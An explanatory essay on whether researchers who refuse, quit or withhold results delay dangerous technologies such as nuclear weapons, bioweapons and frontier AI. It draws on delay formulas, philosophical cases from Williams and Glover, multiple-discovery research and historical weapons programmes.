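# Does refusal by individual researchers slow the development of dangerous technologies?

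## What counts as refusal and how a delay would be measured

Refusal here means a researcher's decision, on grounds of conscience or danger, not to join a project, to leave it, or to withhold results from it. Some physicists stayed out of the atomic bomb projects of the Second World War, and Joseph Rotblat left the American project before it had produced a bomb. In 1974 a group of biologists called on colleagues to put off certain experiments in genetic engineering. More recently, researchers have resigned from the companies that build the most capable AI models and warned the public about the work they had been doing.

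Some people refuse only to avoid taking part in something they think is wrong. Others hope their refusal will delay the technology or prevent it. Whether it does is hard to establish. A resignation has a date and often a letter, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the same person had stayed at work. Any claim that a refusal slowed a technology, or that it made no difference, therefore relies on an estimate of this counterfactual.

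Delay is the time between when a technology arrived and when it would have arrived had nobody refused. It can be shorter or longer than the interruption that caused it. In late 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put off the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since research at the company would carry on in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive had also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in their own research. Lifland estimated that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A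 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model with superintelligence as the end point and got a delay of 126 days. These are forecasts about company policy, and their rough agreement is weak support because they share a model. But they show that the size of a delay depends on the milestone used to measure it.

### The forms of refusal

Researchers who decline to join a project withhold labour that it does not yet depend on. The *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which scientists and engineers can sign, is a standing refusal of this kind. Signatories promise never to take part in designing, testing, producing or maintaining nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or in research they have reason to believe others will use for that purpose. How much labour the pledge removes depends on who signs it. A weapons laboratory loses some labour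 if a warhead designer signs, but probably none if a botanist does.

A project loses more when a researcher quits than when one never joins, even if the number of hours withheld is the same. A researcher who quits takes away tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from colleagues and cannot get from documents, such as which apparatus drifts or which approach the team has already tried and abandoned. Colleagues also lose time to the handover and to training a replacement.

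A researcher who withholds results may keep working at full speed, but everyone who would have read those results has to do without them, including rival teams in other countries. The effect lasts until someone else finds the same thing or the secret gets out, so the delay can be no longer than the time to rediscovery. If three other laboratories are running the same experiment, rediscovery may take only weeks.

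A researcher can also refuse one task and stay on the project. A physicist, for example, might agree to work on reactors but not on warheads. The project then keeps the physicist's knowledge and most of their hours, and a manager can usually give the refused task to someone else. The project may lose nothing if the physicist takes over other work from a colleague who is willing to do that task.

A joint stop, or moratorium, is an agreement by a group of researchers to stop a line of work for a time or until conditions are met. It withdraws many people's labour at once, including that of their potential replacements if the group is wide enough. A joint request does not itself withdraw any labour. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, asked the US government to support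 an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not commit any of them to stop working, so any delay it causes will come through persuasion.

### From an empty post to a later date

Suppose a researcher resigns from a weapons laboratory or an AI company. The post is then vacant for some weeks or months. Colleagues may take over the urgent work and fall behind on their own. The manager advertises the post and interviews candidates, but may not find anyone good enough and may spend the salary on something else.

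A researcher's replaceability is how fully and how quickly someone else can do their work. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used to illustrate it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If that surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, so the surgeon's true effect is fewer than 100 lives saved. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation gave the idea less weight because it now thought that a skilled job someone turns down often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute.

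If the researcher is replaced, the delay also depends on how good the replacement is, how long they take to learn the job, and where they came from. A recruit from outside the field adds labour that the technology would not otherwise have had. Hiring someone from a rival laboratory leaves a vacancy there, so the project recovers but the technology as a whole is still one researcher short.

All of this can happen without delaying the technology, because the missing labour may not have been the bottleneck, the input (people, ideas, materials, computing power) whose shortage sets the pace. If a bomb project is waiting for enough fissile material, a theorist can be absent for four months without delaying the bomb. Similarly, a four-month vacancy on a single task causes no delay if the task could slip by six months without holding anything up, but causes a three-month delay if the task has only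 one month to spare.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sketched how one of its own future projects might run once AI agents do much of the work (METR, 2026). The project takes about 42 days, of which agents work for about eight hours. The rest goes to human work, running the evaluations, and review. Losing a programmer whose work the agents could do would barely change the finishing date, but losing the only qualified reviewer might delay it considerably. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mostly named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. However, they were discussing a hypothetical scenario with advanced AI, and a laboratory that is short of people now may face a different constraint.

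### An estimate for one departure

The chain can be put into a short formula. Over the first year after a departure,

labour lost = s × [v + (12 − v)(1 − q)] / 12

where s is the leaver's share of the project's useful labour, v is the number of months the post is vacant, and q is the replacement's productivity relative to the leaver's, averaged over the rest of the year. During the vacancy the project loses all of the leaver's work; afterwards it loses only the shortfall, 1 − q. Multiplying by e, the responsiveness of progress to labour, turns lost labour into lost progress. An e of 0.5 means that 1% less labour gives about 0.5% less progress.

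In an invented example, the leaver did 0.5% of the project's useful work, the post was empty for four months, and the replacement averages 80% of the leaver's productivity. Over a year, the project loses 4 + 8 × 0.2 = 5.6 months of the leaver's work, or 47%. Multiplied by 0.5%, that is 0.23% of the project's annual labour. With e at 0.5, the loss is about 0.12% of a year's progress, which the project would make up in about ten hours at its normal pace.

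Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the other three as they were.

| Assumption | Value for a shorter delay | Delay | Value for a longer delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of useful labour, s | 0.05% | 1 hour | 5% | 4.3 days |
| Responsiveness of progress, e | 0.1 | 2 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| Months vacant, v | 0 | 4 hours | 12 | 22 hours |
| Replacement's productivity, q | 1 (as good as the leaver) | 7 hours | 0 (no use at all) | 22 hours |

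The leaver's share affects the result most, partly because of its wide range in the table and partly because the effects of vacancy and replacement are more limited. Those two only determine how much of the leaver's work the project recovers. Even if it recovers none, the loss cannot exceed s times e, which is 22 hours in this example. The share has no such low ceiling, and it is also the hardest of the four to observe, because headcount is a bad guide to it. A forum commenter on Coelho's page *Vim vs. VSCode* asks whether AI researchers' contributions might follow an 80/20 pattern, in which a fifth of the people do four-fifths of the work. Nobody there had data. In a project of 200 people, that pattern would give each of the 40 strongest a share of 2% and each of the others 0.125%, so a resignation would delay the project by 1.7 days or by two and a half hours, depending on who left.

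Responsiveness is nearly as uncertain, though economists have ways to estimate it. They call it elasticity, meaning the percentage change in output when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each input's share of spending equals its elasticity if a firm picks the cheapest mix of inputs and doubling every input doubles the output. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training AI models. Using an elasticity of a third instead of 0.5 lowers the result in the example from ten hours to seven. This figure is rough because training is only part of what a laboratory spends on research, and firms may misjudge what their researchers are worth to them. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more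 progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computing power. An answer of "about 40% more" would correspond to an e of 0.5.

One reason to expect e to be below 1 is that researchers working in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work, so each extra one adds less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls this the "stepping on toes" effect. Another reason is dependence on equipment, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in AI companies, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Using raw computing power, they got 2.58, which means that the two replace each other readily. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments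 a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, effectively zero, which means that neither is much use without the other. If the near-zero figure is right, e may be close to 0 when computing power is short and close to 1 when researchers are short, and a value like 0.5 would describe few laboratories at any given moment.

The formula also assumes that one departure does not affect the chances of filling the next post, which is false when many people leave together. If half of the invented project's staff left at once, and every post were still empty for only four months and then filled by someone 80% as productive, the delay over the year would be about six weeks. With no replacements, it would be about fifteen weeks. Coelho also asked how many top researchers would have to quit to halve AI progress for a year, with the companies free to hire. With e at 0.5, the invented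 project's progress would halve only if it had three-quarters less labour throughout the year, after any hiring.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula treats research as a steady flow, but some of it is not. A researcher may have an idea that nobody else would have had for another year. If a researcher who leaves had a one in a thousand chance of having such an idea, that adds about nine hours to the expected delay, nearly as much as the loss of their ordinary labour. In 999 cases out of 1,000, however, it adds nothing.

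It also leaves out the selection effect, in which a project becomes less cautious because its more cautious members leave. If the person who left kept asking for another month of tests, the project may finish sooner without them. It can also finish sooner if the replacement is better at the job. If the post is vacant for four months, a replacement who is 50% more productive makes up the lost work within a year of the departure, and anyone more productive than that puts the project ahead.

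A refusal can also influence the public, colleagues or governments, and this signal effect is separate from the loss of labour. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The variables s, v, q and e do not capture this effect. If such a resignation had even a one-in-a-hundred chance (another invented figure) of bringing in the 60-day waiting rule, the expected delay from the signal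 would be about 1.3 days on Gould and Bostock's estimate, three times the delay from lost labour in the worked example.

How much attention a warning gets may have little to do with who gives it. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) describes earlier warnings as failing to catch on, and thinks that the AI incidents and breakthroughs of 2026 had made people more receptive by the time Coxon quit. If so, the same letter would have gone largely unnoticed a year earlier.

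### Evidence that could show a delay

Historical evidence can show only delays of months or more. If it shows none, there may still have been a shorter delay, such as ten hours.

The most direct evidence of delay is a schedule that slipped. This evidence is stronger if the project recorded its target dates before the refusal and its records link the slip to the missing person's task, since large projects run late for many reasons. A project that met its dates may still have been delayed, because it might otherwise have finished early. Records of unfilled posts give v and some indication of how scarce the skill was, but a vacancy doesn't delay a project if the task has months to spare.

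Participants can sometimes say whether a refusal actually delayed the work when the documents don't show it. Their testimony needs some care, because someone who gave up a career over a weapon has a reason to believe that the sacrifice mattered, and someone who stayed to build it has a reason to believe that it would have been built anyway. If a laboratory director wrote to a superior in the month of the refusal, complaining that a calculation had stopped because there was no one to do it, that complaint is better evidence than either person's memory thirty years later.

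Comparing a project with a rival comes closest to showing what would have happened without refusal. If two teams started at about the same time with similar resources, and only one lost people to refusal, the gap between their finishing dates gives some idea of the delay. But big weapons programmes are seldom that similar. They differ in money, materials and wartime urgency, and any of these can matter more than the loss of a few scientists. The comparison is more reliable when there are many small teams and the losses were unrelated to how the work was going.

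## The view that refusal only changes who does the work

A government that has decided to build a weapon and funded it rarely leaves a post unfilled because one candidate turned it down. The manager offers it to the next candidate. The project then loses only the difference between the two candidates' work, and the weapon is finished at about the same time. In the earlier worked example, the person who left did 0.5% of the useful work, and leaving the post empty for a whole year would have delayed the project by about 22 hours. If someone 95% as productive had taken over at once, the delay would have been about one hour.

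The gap between the best candidate and the next depends partly on how many people apply. Suppose applicants' productivity follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within 15% of the average. The best of a hundred applicants will then typically beat the second best by about 5% of average productivity. With ten applicants the gap is about 8%, and with two it is 17%. So the view is most plausible for jobs that many people can do and want. It is less plausible for the best researchers on a large project. If a laboratory is hiring fifty people and the best of them refuses, the fifty-first-best applicant is hired instead, and the laboratory loses the difference in productivity between those two.

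### George the chemist

A refusal can even speed the work up if the next candidate is keener. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. He is in poor health, and his wife works to support them, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary of his who has no such scruples and will probably push the work along faster. He is making the offer partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

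Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges an act by its effect on everyone's happiness, would find it obvious that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. But Williams meant the case to count against utilitarianism. He was attacking what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Under that doctrine, whether George or his rival does the research matters only through the results. Williams held that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. George may have built his life around his opposition to these weapons, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to set that commitment aside because another man's ambitions have changed which choice has the best results. Williams concluded that the utilitarian answer would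 be wrong for George.

This gives George a reason to refuse even if his refusal delays nothing. Williams stipulated that the rival would take the job, so the case is not evidence about whether real refusals delay anything. He also considered whether George's choice might influence other chemists, but dismissed the idea because George was too obscure and the others had probably made up their minds. Real candidates seldom know who would take the job if they refused, let alone how hard that person would work. The rival's zeal may also matter less than the older chemist fears. If George would have done 0.5% of the laboratory's work, the rival is 20% more productive, and progress responds to labour as in the worked example, George's refusal brings the weapon about four hours closer over the first year.

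### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, "If I don't do it, someone else will." Glover's first worry was that the same reasoning would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else can always be found to do those jobs.

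People often confuse this excuse with a different one, that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers the second with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers at lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral doubts. Since nobody can notice the loss of one bean, each bandit this time takes a single bean from every plate. They go away "pleased to have done no harm", in the English wording that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces. But each bandit has again eaten a hundred beans, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

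Glover drew a principle of divisibility from this. Where harm is a matter of degree, a person who contributes to it has done a fraction of the harm, even if nobody could detect that fraction. Delay can be divided in the same way. No one at a weapons laboratory would notice a delay of ten hours, but a hundred departures that each delayed the work by ten hours would add up to about six weeks.

In Glover's example, though, no one replaces a bandit who stays at home. If another hungry bandit were waiting to take the place of each one who did, a single bandit's change of heart would save no beans. Divisibility therefore doesn't answer the scientist's excuse that someone else would take the job. Glover also didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs. He followed the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include everything that affects the outcome.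 It then becomes roughly "What if everyone took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that nothing much would change.

The excuse fails when the substitutes run out. Glover used elections to explain what he called an absolute threshold: if one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and votes further from the line change nothing. Replacement has a threshold too. Suppose ten posts are open and only twelve people are both able and willing to fill them. The first two refusals barely delay the project, but the third leaves a post empty, as does each one after it. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which an act has bad results if enough people do it, yet no individual seems to make any difference. A refuser who knew that plenty of substitutes remained would be right to expect no delay from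 the loss of their labour, but few refusers know this. If there is a one in five chance that the pool has already run out, the expected delay is a fifth of what an empty post would cause, or a little over four hours in the worked example.

Glover thought the scientist should also count the side effects of taking the job. Someone who turns it down can look for more useful research, which a less scrupulous rival might not have done, and a refusal on principle may slightly change what colleagues think of weapons work. He thought these were usually good reasons to refuse, but weaker ones for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, whose position is close to George's.

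### When several people are close to the same result

Even if nobody takes over the refuser's post, another team may reach the same result. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples and discoveries made only once singletons. In a 1961 paper quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so singletons, rather than multiples, need explaining. In one of his examples, which resembles a refusal to publish, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and other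 scientists made the same discoveries independently.

A simple model shows how much time one withdrawal would cost. Suppose k teams work independently on a problem, and each has the same constant chance, λ, of solving it in a given year. The expected wait for the first solution is 1/(kλ) years. If one team stops, the wait becomes 1/((k − 1)λ), so the delay is

1 / (k(k − 1)λ)

Suppose each team working alone would need ten years on average. If there are two teams and one stops, the expected delay is five years. With five teams it is six months, and with ten it is about forty days. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of teams, so one team's refusal matters much less when many teams are doing the work.

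Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others were trying and failing. He wrote that a discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while, if the number of people working on it keeps falling. He also thought that a genius does work that would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser scientists, so in the model, losing a genius is like losing several teams at once.

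Measured rates of independent discovery are lower than the famous cases suggest. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed the research and found independent discovery relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for others. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he tentatively estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. Both figures probably understate how replaceable discoverers are, because most people stop working on a problem once they read that someone has solved it. A weapon that governments badly want is also the kind of big idea that Clancy found more likely to be discovered independently.

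All of this concerns discoveries and applies only partly to engineering. Different people can invent the same device independently, as Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle did with the jet engine in the 1930s. But a team that has the same idea a month later may still need years to build the factory, obtain the materials and solve thousands of smaller problems. If the leading team stops, the delay is the gap between the two teams' finishing dates, which can be far longer than the gap between their ideas. And if only one government is paying for the work, there may be no second team.

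Within a single project, the view may apply better to engineering than to discovery. Merton accepted that fairly routine problems are bound to be solved once a scientist works on them seriously. A project made up mostly of such problems can lose any one of its engineers and still solve them, provided it can hire a replacement.

### What replacement costs an employer

An employer who runs short of willing specialists can raise pay or lower the entry standard. Higher pay attracts people with milder objections, as well as people who have no objections but have a better job elsewhere. If the employer raises everyone's pay, most of the extra cost goes to staff who never left. Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers on $200,000 a year, twenty resign on grounds of conscience, and it must offer 10% more to attract twenty equally good people. Giving everyone the same rise increases its payroll from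 $40 million to $44 million, so each replacement in effect costs $400,000, twice as much as the person who left. The laboratory could pay only the newcomers more, for an extra $400,000 in all, but the other 180 researchers would probably find out and might ask for the same rise.

Lowering the hiring standard may be cheaper. If the laboratory can get people who are 80% as productive at the old salary, it needs 25 of them to do the work of 20, which adds $1 million to the payroll. If each new hire also takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time in the first year, the laboratory is two and a half researchers short for that year. It is reasonable to assume that 25 weaker researchers can do the work of 20 stronger ones in routine testing, but much less so on a problem that only a few people understand.

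Neither method works once there is nobody left to hire. Suppose the laboratory has 200 posts and 1,000 people could do the work. More than 800 of them would have to refuse at any salary before a post stayed empty. If only 250 people could do the work, the fifty-first refusal would be enough. If rival employers hold on to 600 of the 1,000, the laboratory can choose from only 400, and it runs short once more than 200 of them refuse. Its costs start to rise well before that point, because it has to hire people who are less able or who want more money.

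A government can pay for more doctorates, but it takes several years to train more chemists. Until then, enough refusals can delay even a well-funded project. Someone who believes that researchers who refuse are simply replaced can accept this and still doubt that refusals have often come close to the number needed, since usually only a few of the many people who could do the work refuse.

### What should happen if the view is right

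If refusal only changes who does the work, employers should fill the posts of those who refuse within weeks or months, at similar pay and with little loss of quality. Projects should stay on schedule, or slip only for reasons unrelated to the refusals. A project that stays on schedule is stronger evidence for this view if records also show that someone else took over the refuser's task and finished it on time.

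If refusal only changes who does the work, then when a whole team or company withdraws, others should take the work over. Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that Google left after staff protests, is a recent case to check. When researchers withhold a result, others should publish it soon afterwards, and sooner in crowded fields. Studies of scientists' deaths can test whether others take over the work when a researcher is lost for reasons unrelated to conscience.

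Evidence against the view would include funded posts that stayed empty while managers complained that they could find nobody, or a task that stopped when one person left and resumed only when that person returned. If the view is right, such delays should be rare and occur mostly where very few people can do the work or where a large share of the qualified people refuse together.

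## The view that scarce skill makes refusal costly to a project

Very few people can design a nuclear weapon well. One insider thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty in the 1970s. Another put the late-1980s figure at seventy. A new recruit with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. If a dozen designers had resigned together, the government could have hired a dozen physicists within months, but they would have needed years to become designers. People who think refusal can seriously delay a technology have this kind of work in mind.

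### What weapons designers could not write down

These estimates come from interviews by two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they asked how much of a designer's skill exists only in people. A later version, published under MacKenzie's name in *Knowing Machines*, lists more than forty people they interviewed between 1989 and 1991, all current or retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories.

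The designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these left out important physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. They therefore had to judge which parts of a calculation to trust, and whether small differences between one weapon and the next mattered. Each month, factories sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 reports of nicked or scratched parts for each weapon system, and the designers decided which parts to accept. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook, but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

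Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' definition of tacit knowledge, which includes both knowledge that hasn't been written down yet and knowledge that perhaps can't be. A laboratory can protect itself against a resignation by having staff document the first kind, but it can pass on the second kind only by having people work together for years.

The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the case for more tests was stronger if their work depended on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on advanced weapons with narrow margins for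 error. Simpler weapons tolerate more error and may need less judgement.

Younger nuclear weapon designers learned from older ones and from seeing their own predictions fail in tests. When the United States suspended testing for three years from 1958, some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. After testing resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated how much ageing affected some weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and experienced people retired without training successors, even a state with complete files would have to reinvent much of the work. In that limited sense, the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament hard to reverse.

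The delay has been measured in at least one case. To refurbish its W76 warheads, the United States needed a material codenamed Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008 and that the responsible agency spent $69 million on problems with Fogbank. According to the audit passage in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, instead blamed bad management, because the auditors also found that the agency had a plan for this risk and failed to carry it out. Both explanations can be true, since better managers would have kept an expert or two. But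 this delay followed the loss of nearly all the agency's experts, and if one of several had resigned in 1990, the others could have taught a successor.

### Staffing and management in biological weapons programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that a state can gather the information and expertise for a biological weapon and still fail. Her 2014 book of the same name drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and also covered Iraq and South Africa. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debate the book's findings with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

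Iraq's programme began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling party. Widespread refusal would have a similar effect, since it would also mean choosing staff from a restricted pool instead of hiring the most able people.

The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists but wasted much of their skill. It placed its facilities far apart and kept teams ignorant of one another's work, so a method that succeeded at one site often did not reach the others. Staff who feared punishment faked results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that the Soviet and American programmes had achieved about the same by the 1960s, although the Soviet one started twenty years earlier. The American programme was repeatedly reorganised, its projects stopped and started, and it had no senior manager to defend its budget. Both countries suffered delays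 and failures when they moved work to new places and new teams.

These findings support the view that money and documents cannot replace skilled people, but they offer less support for the idea that one person's refusal matters. Much of the skill belonged to teams whose members each knew a part. A project could therefore lose more than the sum of the members' work if such a team broke up, but it might lose little if one member left and the others could cover the gap. The loss is also smaller when a researcher leaves a badly run programme, because some of that person's skill was already being wasted.

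Jacques Hymans, a political scientist in the roundtable, asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if it was as badly organised as the book described. He suggested that its size and disorder had let scientists escape political interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some facility directors and politicians had overcome the system's faults. If she is right, a few good managers may have been the people whose refusal would have hurt the programme most.

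### Three conditions for a long delay

One person's absence can cost a project months or years if three conditions hold together:

- Skill is very unequally distributed, so the next-best person is much slower or cannot do the task at all.
- The task is a bottleneck.
- Training a successor takes longer than the project can wait.

Losing someone with a scarce skill does not necessarily delay a project much. Suppose fifty designers each do 2% of a project's work, one resigns, and training a successor takes five years. If the percentage fall in progress is half the percentage fall in labour, as in the earlier worked example, the project loses about 18 days over the five years. The delay is small because the other 49 designers keep working and no task has to wait for the person who left.

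The result is very different if a task does have to wait. Let t be the months needed to find and train a successor, m the months of work the leaver still had to do on the task, q the successor's productivity relative to the leaver's, and f the months by which the task can slip without holding up the project. Then

delay = t + m(1/q − 1) − f

or zero, if the result is negative. Suppose six months of work remain, the task can slip by a year, and a successor needs five years of training before working as fast as the leaver. The project finishes four years late. If a colleague could learn the task in nine months, it would finish on time.

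Geoffrey Taylor's wartime work at Los Alamos may have nearly met all three conditions. The laboratory's plutonium bomb came to depend on solving a problem in hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move, which its nuclear physicists knew less well than their own subject. Their early work was too formal and mathematical, and Taylor, a British specialist with extensive experience of such problems, supplied most of the intuition they lacked, according to an account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote. But the laboratory was also working on the problem through experiments and massive calculations, so nobody can say how many months he saved.

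Britain's own bomb project, which began in 1947, is evidence that withholding skilled labour can slow weapons development. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of its slow progress to other government organisations, which had different priorities and obstructed the release of skilled staff. Those organisations were not acting on grounds of conscience, but the project still went without the staff. It also had less money for producing plutonium, so the staff shortage explains only part of the delay.

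### States that repeated the work

The main evidence against this view is that determined states have managed without the original experts. The intervals below, in years, come from the dates MacKenzie and Spinardi give for the five countries with well-documented programmes.

| Country | Start of programme to first atomic test | First atomic test to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 |
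| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 9 | 3 |

Only Britain had significant personal contact with an earlier successful team. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and decided to copy it. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, requested 70 people, he was asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that the stolen information had not much reduced the experimental work. Britain, which had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, also set out to copy the American bomb. In 1944 its planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

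So the work was slow even with documents, though it was possible with enough money and time. It is unclear how much of that time countries spent relearning skills, because each also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some were in less of a hurry than wartime America. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say how long design takes.

Livermore is a cleaner test because it could draw on the existing American stock of these materials. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and bad relations between the laboratories made it hard to learn from Los Alamos staff in person. Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were failures or disappointments, and its first success came in March 1955. However, Livermore had chosen to try new designs instead of copying old ones.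 The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which suggests that newcomers can manage without the original experts if they are cautious.

In the 1960s Livermore tested how far published knowledge could take outsiders by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts that they succeeded, though they did not have to build it. In a summary of their research for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi stressed that Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering that its physicists had underestimated. By contrast with the Livermore test, Iraq's nuclear programme bought equipment and software and searched the literature thoroughly, but still had no bomb after some fifteen years, when war interrupted it in 1991. Inspectors found it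 short of skilled people, but Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced it onto a harder route.

The hydrogen bomb dates point to another weakness in the view. Three of the four later countries moved from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. They knew that it was possible, and the designers thought that written knowledge was more useful for this step than for the first bomb. A specialist whom nobody could replace in a field's first year may therefore have hundreds of possible replacements ten years later. Once one team has succeeded, others know which approaches are worth trying, related industries train people with useful experience, and firms sell machines that do what once took rare skill.

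Supporters of the view can reply that a later start is itself a delay. If a project must wait two years for someone else to learn the skill, the technology may arrive two years later, even if the skill then becomes common. But the project may recover some of the lost time. If better tools developed in those two years shorten a five-year project to four, the technology arrives only one year late.

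### What should happen if the view is right

If skilled researchers are hard to replace, projects should fall behind schedule when key people leave, and the delays should continue after the posts are filled, until the successors have learned the job. The disruption should be worst in new fields and small teams, and when colleagues leave together. The German dismissals of 1933, which drove out many scientists at once, are one possible test of these predictions.

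If projects depend on a few people with scarce skills, employers should also pay heavily to keep them. Suppose each month of delay would cost a company $50 million, and it thinks a researcher's departure has a one in ten chance of causing a six-month delay. It should be willing to pay up to $30 million to prevent the departure, even if the researcher's ordinary work is worth far less. The very high pay of some AI researchers fits this prediction, but a company may also pay to keep someone away from a rival. In that case, the departure would change which company finishes first and might not delay the technology. Heavy spending to keep a specialist whom no rival is trying to hire would be better evidence that the work cannot go on without them.

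## The views that what matters is who remains and who is persuaded

The selection view is that researchers who refuse tend to be the cautious ones. A company can replace them and keep to its schedule, but the project becomes less careful. The signal view also treats lost labour as secondary, but it is more hopeful, because a refusal can persuade colleagues, voters or governments, who may slow the project far more than the loss of one researcher would.

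### When the cautious leave

In August 2026 several people worried about AI argued online over whether researchers who share their worry should quit. One of them guessed that if some of the worried researchers left and most of the others stayed, AI development would slow by 1% and awareness of the risk within the field would fall by 10%. The writer gave no data or calculation for either figure.

Arithmetic alone can produce the same ratio. If a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them worried, and ten of the worried ones quit, it loses 1% of its researchers but 10% of its worried ones. If it then hires ten people from a pool in which one in twenty is worried, it regains nearly all the labour but almost none of the caution. The ratio depends on how common the worry is. If 500 of the 1,000 were worried and a tenth of them quit, the company would lose 5% of its researchers and, as before,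 10% of its worried ones.

If a technology is five years away, slowing progress by 1% delays it by about 18 days. Whether that delay is worth losing a tenth of the field's cautious people depends on what they were achieving. If managers ignored them, the project loses nothing when they leave. If one of them could hold back a release, that person's departure could matter more than the other nine combined.

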